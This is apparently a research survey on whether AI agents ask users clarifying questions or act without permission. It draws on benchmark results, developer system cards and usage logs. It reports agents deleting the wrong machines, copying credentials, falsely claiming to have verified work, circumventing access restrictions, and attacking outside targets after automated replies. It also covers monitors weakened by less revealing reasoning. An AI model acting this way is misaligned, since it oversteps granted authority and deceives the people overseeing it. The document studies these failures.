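On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained slightly more per question than Gemini 3 Pro, and its solve rate was 22 points higher with a user than without one. Some of that gain may come from how the variants were classified. Without a user, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the others, which suggests that its own runs were used to classify them. If so, it happened to fail the 31 outcome-critical variants every time, and it would probably have solved some of them on another try without asking.

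#### Needed questions that agents skipped

*LHAW* reports ask rates by variant class for only one model on one benchmark, GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany. The model asked in 74% of attempts at outcome-critical variants, 73% at divergent ones and 58% at benign ones. The 16-point difference between outcome-critical and benign variants is about the size of its margin of error, even if every attempt is treated as independent. When the prompt made the agent plan first, it asked more often on benign variants (88%) than on outcome-critical ones (77%). How often GPT-5.2 asked therefore depended only weakly, if at all, on whether the answer mattered.

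For models that rarely asked questions, the overall rate of asking gives a lower bound on the missed-question rate for outcome-critical variants. These variants make up 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro set, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts. Even if all of its questions had been on outcome-critical variants, it would have asked in at most 11 ÷ 31, or 35%, of those attempts, so its missed-question rate on them was at least 65%. The same calculation gives at least 61% for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 62% on TheAgentCompany.

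However, one agent may be able to solve a variant that another agent fails. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Pro's outcome-critical variants that each model solved.

| Model | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 39% | 35% |

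Sonnet 4.5 solved about 14 of the 31 outcome-critical variants without the deleted information, so many of the questions it skipped were unnecessary. It also did nearly as well on the divergent and benign variants as it did with complete instructions. But it solved about 30 of the outcome-critical variants when it had the full instructions, and only about 15 when it could have asked for the missing information. Across all 100 variants, not asking was mostly harmless, but Sonnet 4.5 failed to solve about 15 that it probably would have solved with the missing information.

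The exact numbers are uncertain because scores can evidently change by 4 to 9 points between repeat runs. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on this benchmark, yet its scores in the three classes moved by that much between the run without a user and the run with one. Sonnet 4.5's 48-point shortfall is far larger than this variation.

An agent can also score lower with a user than with complete instructions because it words its questions badly or misuses the answers. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved every outcome-critical variant when the instruction was complete, but 70% of them when it had to ask. The judge model flagged poorly targeted questions in 68% of Opus 4.5's failed attempts that included questions, and too few questions in 54%.

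Agents failed to ask useful questions about most of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' software tasks, and other benchmarks show the same behavior. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues estimate that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal is underspecified.

### Describing the user as busy

*LHAW* also tested whether agents drop their least useful questions first. Its researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants with different descriptions of the user. The description of the busiest user said not to disturb them unless going ahead would cause a factual failure. Gain here means the increase in the average share of intermediate checks passed, compared with having no user.

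| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy with important tasks | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user. When the user had no description, it asked 80 fewer questions than it asked the waiting user and scored only 2.3 points lower. It asked the busy user another 62 fewer and lost a further 6.6 points, almost four times as much per question dropped.

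If training makes an agent more reluctant to ask any question, the agent could first drop questions that matter little, which would look like better inference, and only later drop questions that affect the result. A small fall in the ask rate with no loss of success is therefore consistent with either better inference or greater reluctance to ask.

Other evidence also suggests that agents can skip some questions with little loss of reward. When Zhang limited agents to between one and three questions, the demand on the user's attention fell by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions.

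### Looking first and asking later

Searching for an answer before asking, as Claude Sonnet 4 tended to do in Ambig-SWE, is sensible if the answer is in the files, but otherwise it delays the question. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of that delay on 84 LHAW variants by disabling the question tool and supplying the missing information at fixed points in the run.

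When an MCP-Atlas task lacked its goal, agents solved 40% of variants if they never received it, 78% if they received it 10% of the way through, and 50% if they received it 30% of the way through. By 70%, receiving it no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, still gave a smaller benefit until about halfway. Agents can therefore safely spend some time looking for a missing file, but they should ask about a missing goal early.

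The same researchers ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which agents could choose when to ask. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Asking about the goal is usually too late to help by then, so an agent can count as having asked even if it didn't ask when the answer would have been useful.

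### Details that only the user knows

A more direct test separates details an agent can infer from details it cannot. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes 130 tasks with missing details, set in a simulated iPhone whose fictional owner has a history of 3,051 recorded events. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Each agent received the full history and could ask a simulated user questions.

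| Model | Inferable details correct | User-only details asked about | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.8% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

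Even the best agent failed to ask about more than half of the details that only the user knew. Claude Opus 5 inferred the most details correctly and also asked the most questions, at 0.35 per task. If agents asked less because they inferred better, we might expect it to have asked the fewest. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that asking fewer questions is a sign of good inference.

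Ning and colleagues then varied how much of the history the agents could see. More history should remove questions about the usual restaurant and leave questions about the number of guests unchanged, but it reduced both needless and needed questions. With the full history, the share of user-only details that Qwen3.8-27B asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. These percentages fit 38 and 24 of 113 details, which would make the margin of error on the difference about ±11.5 points, so the 12.4-point fall only just exceeds it.

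No training took place between those runs, so having more to infer from can itself make an agent skip questions it needs, perhaps because it relies on past behaviour to answer questions that past behaviour cannot answer. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered whether to ask, then argued for guessing instead. In other failures, the agent never noticed that there was a decision to make. For example, one agent that had not been told the dates for a round trip booked it with the app's default dates.

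Claude Sonnet 5 asked for more information, but not more selectively, when it had to look for gaps before starting. It asked for 85.0% of the details that only the user could provide, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But the share of its requests that were needed fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

Newer models also often ask about requirements the user has already stated. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives computer-using agents requests from simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% concerned one the user had left out. On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%, respectively).

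### How good the guesses are

The benign explanation also requires models to guess unstated requirements well. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 requirements for three kinds of task (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed only a little better than the weaker Llama 3.3 70B. Its rate was 44.7%, about a fifth higher than Llama's.

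Models guessed conventions much better than special cases. They reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. A customer's cutoff in days is even less of a convention. Trinh and colleagues suggest that knowledge of conventions may mislead coding agents, which fill gaps with common engineering practice even when the task requires something else. Agents recognised gaps in specialised database tasks somewhat more easily.

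The guesses also became less reliable after some model updates. When a developer updated a model, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim without being told to. Yang and colleagues didn't measure clarifying questions, and their models predate the agents above. But their results imply that an update can make it necessary for an agent to ask a question it was previously right to skip.

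An agent may also reach a correct result by luck. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents use websites while receiving images from a first-person camera, and some requests don't make clear which item the user means. The researchers reviewed 78 successful runs on these ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations still called for different choices. If an evaluation scored only the outcome, all 69 would count as good inference.

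#### Memorised solutions

A model can also guess correctly because it has memorised the solution, as Qwen 3 Coder may have done with one of Ambig-SWE's public bug reports. On the benchmark, this looks the same as inferring what the user wants. In a private project, the agent would have no published fix to remember.

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also come from public GitHub projects. In *LHAW*, deleting details from the instructions reduced average success least on this benchmark, from 91% to 73%, compared with a fall from 96% to 44% on MCP-Atlas. Every model tested on both benchmarks also asked questions less often on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents may have found the missing details in the code, which would support the benign explanation. They may also have remembered the solutions, or their training may have discouraged questions specifically in coding tasks.

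Researchers could distinguish memory from inference by changing the missing fact. If the original export task used a 90-day cutoff, they could change it to 75 days in both the project's files and the hidden test. An agent that reads the files would find 75, while one that relies on memory would still use 90. To test whether agents ask, researchers could also remove the number from the files, so that an agent could get it only by asking the simulated user.

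Ning and colleagues tested agents on a phone with a fictional owner and, where possible, chose details that only the user would know and that differed from the app's default values. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain why the agents skipped most of the questions they needed to ask.

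## Developers' reports of unrequested actions, 2025–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that some of their agents took actions nobody had asked for. Most of these reports are in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. They count unauthorised actions rather than cases where an agent failed to ask a question, and the rates rose between some models and fell between others. The reports therefore don't establish that newer agents have stopped checking with the user.

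### Missing information and missing permission

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, misbehaved while working for OpenAI staff.

| Situation | What the agent did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines | Could not find them, so it stopped processes and removed working files on three others | Information and permission |
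| A user asked it to keep a data-processing job running | Found stored login credentials and copied them to another machine | Permission |
| It was editing a research draft | Wrote that it had verified an equation, knowing that it had not | Neither |

Only the first incident called for a clarifying question, such as "Which machines did you mean?" In the second, the agent knew what the user wanted but needed consent for its method. In the third, the agent only had to tell the truth. In its monitoring, OpenAI classifies all three as misaligned, meaning that the agent's behaviour departed from what people intended.

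The monitoring would probably miss cases where an agent fails to ask a necessary question but does nothing unauthorised. For example, an agent that was asked to change an export might guess a 90-day cutoff for inactive customers instead of asking the user for one.

Training can also correct one fault without the other. Suppose that going ahead succeeds in a share *g* of attempts and stopping to ask succeeds in a share *a*. The grader subtracts a penalty *λ* whenever it catches an unauthorised step, which happens in a share *u* of the attempts that go ahead. Asking then has the higher expected reward when:

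*a* > *g* − *λu*

With nobody to answer, *a* is 0. Suppose working around a restriction succeeds 60% of the time, and the grader detects it 70% of the time and subtracts 1 point. The expected reward is then −0.1, so the model learns to stop. Guessing the cutoff breaks no rule, so *u* is 0 and guessing still earns more reward than asking, as in the GRPO example. A developer could therefore train an agent to respect its limits without making it ask more clarifying questions.

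### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model as "at times overly agentic" in coding and computer use, where it took risky actions without first seeking permission. In computer use, this behaviour had increased since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the increase was too small to affect the decision to release the model, but its summary of the finding includes no rate or cause.

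Yet Opus 4.6 asked about more of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks than the other three models did. An agent can therefore overstep its authority in some settings and still be relatively willing to ask for information in others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reported low rates of undesirable behaviour overall but had no separate section on overly agentic actions. The Opus 4.6 card had one, covering both coding and the use of graphical interfaces. Part of the difference between the cards may come from closer scrutiny, since developers are more likely to find a problem when they test for it specifically.

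*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.5 had a 25.0% failure rate on a test of destructive actions in production systems, compared with 0.8% for the newer Mythos Preview. In another test, set in the coding agent Claude Code, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. That test supplied the beginning of the model's response, so its rates don't describe ordinary use. The large drop in these rates between models still counts against the idea that newer agents steadily become more reckless.

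Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 describe training in almost the same words and don't reveal what changed between the two models. Both list reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among several techniques. They don't specify how much training either model had on agentic tasks, or whether anyone was available to answer its questions during training.

Anthropic suggests a training explanation for a related problem. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 assisted with some kinds of misuse through a graphical interface that it rarely or never assisted with in text. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in that setting. If unrequested actions have the same cause, they would result from safety training that doesn't carry over well, rather than from a reward for finishing tasks. However, Opus 4.5 gave similar results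 for misuse, so this would not explain why unrequested actions increased.

### GPT-5.6 and persistence

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 is better controlled than most comparisons between finished models. OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff in three steps:

1. Take the history of a real session up to its final turn.
2. Have each model continue from the same history, while another model simulates the responses of the tools.
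3. Have an automated monitor read the continuation, including the model's reasoning, and rate any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use.

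Both models continued from the same histories, so differences in their tasks cannot explain the result. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, the settings at which a model reasons longest before acting. Its staff use these settings widely. The effect could also be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. Developers can change effort settings and prompts without retraining the model. Training may have made the model more persistent, but OpenAI does not attribute the increase to a reward. In AbstentionBench, the same checkpoint of s1.1 similarly abstained less when it had more room to reason.

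One of two other relevant tests in the card measures how well models follow the system message's policy on when to get the user's confirmation during computer use.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
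| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The scores barely changed over five models. GPT-5.6 Sol still sought confirmation when its instructions specified when to do so, even though it overstepped more often in coding sessions. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to the agent's assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Instructions that specify when to seek confirmation leave less room for that assumption.

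The second test measures whether an agent can complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. On a stricter measure that also required a correct solution, both scored 0.44. OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them while also making it more autonomous. If GPT-5.5 had those prompts in this comparison, they could explain some or all of its higher score for avoiding overwrites.

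### Agents that no longer stop at an obstacle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closest to describing agents that stopped turning to the user. It discusses an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction in their environment, they "would simply stop and return to the user", but this one often kept trying.

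In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked external access. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

This account is consistent with the claim that training for long tasks makes agents less likely to return to the user, but it gives no rates. An agent that does return may only report that it could not submit the result, without asking a question. OpenAI also notes that the earlier models were both less persistent and unable to find a way to continue, so they did not stop only out of restraint.

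OpenAI names only one specific cause, which is that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a run grew longer. Training them to remember helped them stay within those instructions for longer. An agent that has forgotten the words "only on Slack" has no reason to ask whether it may post elsewhere, so its failure to ask reflects poor memory rather than a learned reluctance to ask.

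OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with this extra training and a new monitor that can interrupt a session. The company observed no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI added the training and the monitor at the same time, the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

### Improvement in GPT-6 Astra

Two months after GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI repeated the simulation of internal coding sessions on 54,218 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag is independent, the true fall is probably between 30% and 69%. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

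Serious incidents are rare even for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about one in 740 tasks. Failures to ask are far more common in the benchmarks described earlier, where agents often left more than half of the gaps in their instructions unaddressed. The incidents that developers describe in detail are the most serious ones, so they are poor evidence of how an agent handles an ordinary gap.

Some of the fall in flags could come from the monitor, which relies on the model's reasoning, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. To explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the sessions in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about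 57% fewer serious flags.

Tests built around obstacles showed larger differences. When the environment refused access or displayed a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI wrote this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on it.

OpenAI also placed the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complex permissions. It measured how often they caused harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, with and without a policy on when they should ask for approval.

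| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half without any change to its training. Like the models that asked good questions when prompted to, Sol could behave more carefully than it did by default. Astra behaved almost as carefully without the policy as with it. The test measures outcomes, not requests for approval, and every task allowed a safer method, so an agent could also have avoided harm without asking.

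OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra credits the improvement to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also says that its training penalises unauthorised actions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have helped reduce overeager actions in Astra, as the formula above predicts if the penalty was large enough. But OpenAI made many changes at once, so comparing Sol with Astra cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

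### A model that asks and then goes ahead

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real systems were involved.

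This is close to an experiment on underspecified tasks, because the model stayed the same and only the completeness of the instructions changed. When the instructions were incomplete, Astra sometimes assumed that it could go ahead.

According to OpenAI's account of the AISI results, Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A study that counted only requests to the user would have recorded a high rate of asking and missed the cases in which Astra proceeded without a user's reply. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

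AISI's comparison of Astra with earlier models also conflicts with OpenAI's. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out these simulated attacks. In OpenAI's own test of unusually hard cybersecurity tasks, Sol attacked systems outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra in what appears to be the same test. Whether Astra is more or less overeager than Sol therefore depends on the test. Astra's greater skill in cybersecurity may also have made it more likely to attempt or complete an attack.

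### Scope and "laziness"

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was less honest about what it had done, and it had a problem with "scope authorization", meaning that it pushed ahead without asking the user for permission and sometimes used external tools when this might be unsafe. The report does not include rates for either problem.

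The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task "hits friction". Of all these reports, this comes closest to the reward explanation. A model trained not to give up at an obstacle may also learn not to go back to the user. But Jain did not attribute the regression to such training, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

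Developers may also deliberately discourage some requests for confirmation. The GPT-5.6 card includes a test for agents that avoid work by asking for confirmation they don't need. OpenAI counts a request as unnecessary only if the task is clear enough to carry out and no policy or ambiguity calls for confirmation, so a useful clarifying question would not count. OpenAI used the test to see whether a monitor could detect the behaviour, and does not describe using the test as a training reward. If a developer trained on a similar judgement, the effect on clarifying questions would depend on how well the grader recognised missing information. A grader that overlooked the missing cutoff in the export task would penalise the agent for asking about it.

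## How users of Claude Code delegate, interrupt and get asked

Logs of everyday use show how agents handle ordinary work, where failing to ask a question may waste only a few minutes of the user's time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude still asks questions, and it asks more often on harder tasks. Users approve fewer of its actions by hand as they gain experience, so they may prefer an agent that seldom checks in. But most of the evidence for that preference concerns requests for permission, and someone tired of those may still want the agent to ask about missing information.

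### How often Claude asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared questions and interruptions in about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check the classifications.

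On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic shows the rates only in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. If the 16.4% figure is right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

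Claude Code, a heavily used agent, therefore still asks clarifying questions. It may ask less than it once did, but the study can't show this because it includes no earlier or chat-tuned model for comparison. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. That training could be offsetting a pressure against asking, so Claude's questions don't show what an outcome reward would do by itself.

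Anthropic interprets the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also involve more decisions. If each decision had a 2% chance of prompting a question, Claude would ask in about 8% of turns with four decisions and 17% of turns with nine, even if it were no better at recognising which decisions needed the user's input. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

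The study also grouped the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These are the most common reasons in each sample.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or correct Claude | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, unresponsive or doing too much | 17% |
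| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stops to clarify a vague request, it is clearly asking a clarifying question, and many of the choices it offers between approaches probably count too. When it stops for approval, it is asking for permission. Claude stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks. If the same shares applied there, it would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of all turns on those tasks and to offer a choice in about 6%.

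Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections. A question from Claude might have prevented some of these, but others corrected plain mistakes.

### A lower rate in public projects

An independent dataset suggests that Claude asks less often. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software repositories, and looked at the Claude Code sessions separately to compare them with Anthropic's study. Claude asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the finished code it had written, while users interrupted it more often, in 3.5–5.2% of turns.

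Anthropic's 16.4% and the 3% in *SWE-chat* are not directly comparable, although Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. The 16.4% applies only to the most complex tasks, while the 3% is an average over all tasks. The two studies may also count different things. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification stop is a call to Claude Code's built-in question tool. If the researchers counted only those calls, they missed any question Claude wrote as ordinary text. The whole dataset contains 8,601 calls to the question tool and about 229,000 user prompts, or 3.8 calls per 100 prompts, which is close to the reported 3%.

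The developers also differ from typical users. They work on public projects and chose to publish their logs through a tool called Entire, whose own repository supplied about 16% of the sessions. If a developer abandoned an agent's work altogether, the session usually didn't reach the dataset, so the agents' worst guesses may be missing.

Both studies found that agents asked more questions in more demanding work. In the public projects, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written, restructured or connected, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. The turns that involved writing code also took longer, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 3.5.

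The share of turns in which Claude asked for clarification stayed roughly level across the logs, which cover January to September 2026. If each new model asked less than the last, that share should have fallen as users upgraded. But it could also have stayed level because changes cancelled out, such as a decline in one model and an increase in another, or a shift in the kinds of tasks users brought.

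### Wrong guesses that users noticed

A low ask rate is a problem only if Claude needed to ask more often. Neither study measures how often it needed to ask, but user complaints are partial evidence.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for points where a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Their data included an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 such episodes and label their causes. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misinterpreted the request, and 44% of those misreadings were traced to an underspecified instruction. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling, when the developer wanted numbered pages.

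Users objected to problems that came from underspecified instructions about once in 176 turns in command-line sessions, most of which used Claude Code, and about once in 43 turns in code-editor sessions, which mostly used other agents. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of episodes per turn by the share that came from underspecified instructions.

These figures are a minimum because they leave out wrong guesses that users fixed without comment and guesses that happened to be right. The labels are also imprecise, since GPT-5.4's labels for the cause matched the researchers' in only 72% of a checked sample. The results don't give a missed-question rate because nobody counted how many instructions were incomplete.

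Baumann and colleagues used a broader measure and found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code, roughly 15 times as often as Claude asked for clarification. They suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. However, pushback is a poor measure of how many questions Claude should have asked, because it includes reports of broken code and changes of mind, which a question at the start would not have prevented.

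Most wrong guesses are also easy to correct. In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did not damage the software. Users may reasonably prefer that to being asked. If answering a question takes 20 seconds and a wrong guess wastes a turn of 45 seconds, the median in Anthropic's study, asking saves time only when the guess has more than a 44% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess wastes a 45-minute turn, asking saves time when that chance is above 0.7%. An agent that suits its users would therefore rarely ask on short tasks and ask much more readily on long ones. This assumes that the user notices the wrong guess, which they might not if, for example, the agent chose a plausible cutoff for counting customers as inactive.

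### What experienced users hand over

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Longer turns would also give users more time to interrupt, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they pay closer attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

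The figures for experienced users come from unusually heavy users. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have preferred auto-approval from the start. If so, part of the trend reflects which users kept using the product rather than a change in their behavior.

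Auto-approval removes requests for permission, but it is not an instruction to stop asking for information. A user might be happy for Claude to edit any file in the project and still want it to ask how many days make a customer inactive. Requests for permission also wear people down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them, and the independent developer Simon Willison agrees that the problem is real. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests. The agent learns very little from a request that almost always gets the same reply. A good clarifying question doesn't have this problem, because the answer, such as the number of days, changes what the agent builds.

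Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, even when the developers complained repeatedly. Other agents in the same logs went ahead without confirmation they needed, in one case to finalise a software release. Participants in Sun and colleagues' user study valued clarifying questions but not excessive or repetitive ones. People's tolerance therefore seems to depend on both how useful the questions are and how many there are, though none of these results shows how many are too many.

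### Whether delegation reduces questions

Users' preference for fewer questions can explain a low ask rate only if it affects how often the agent asks. It can do so even without retraining. *LHAW* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a third fewer questions when told that its user was very busy.

A product can also infer the preference from a user's behaviour. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it requests approval based on the user's past decisions. If the user has approved 95% of requests, the agent records a preference for fewer check-ins and stops seeking approval for low-risk plans, but it still asks about security-sensitive files. However, a record of approvals is poor evidence of whether a user wants clarifying questions, since someone who approves every edit may never have been asked what they wanted.

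It is just as plausible that the influence runs the other way, because users may hand over more work when an agent succeeds. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees surveyed by Anthropic reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said that both their use and their productivity had risen. Neither result shows which change came first or includes a count of Claude's questions.

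The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If new training had made Claude suddenly less willing to stop, a jump at each release would have been more likely. Anthropic suggests that users had grown more trusting and ambitious and that the product had improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled by mid-February, which also suggests that turn length depends heavily on who is using the agent. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also reports long runs, with the top 0.1% of agents in its data running for more than an hour. However, a turn can last longer because the task is bigger, so turn length is weak evidence of how many questions Claude held back.

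#### Users who know what they want

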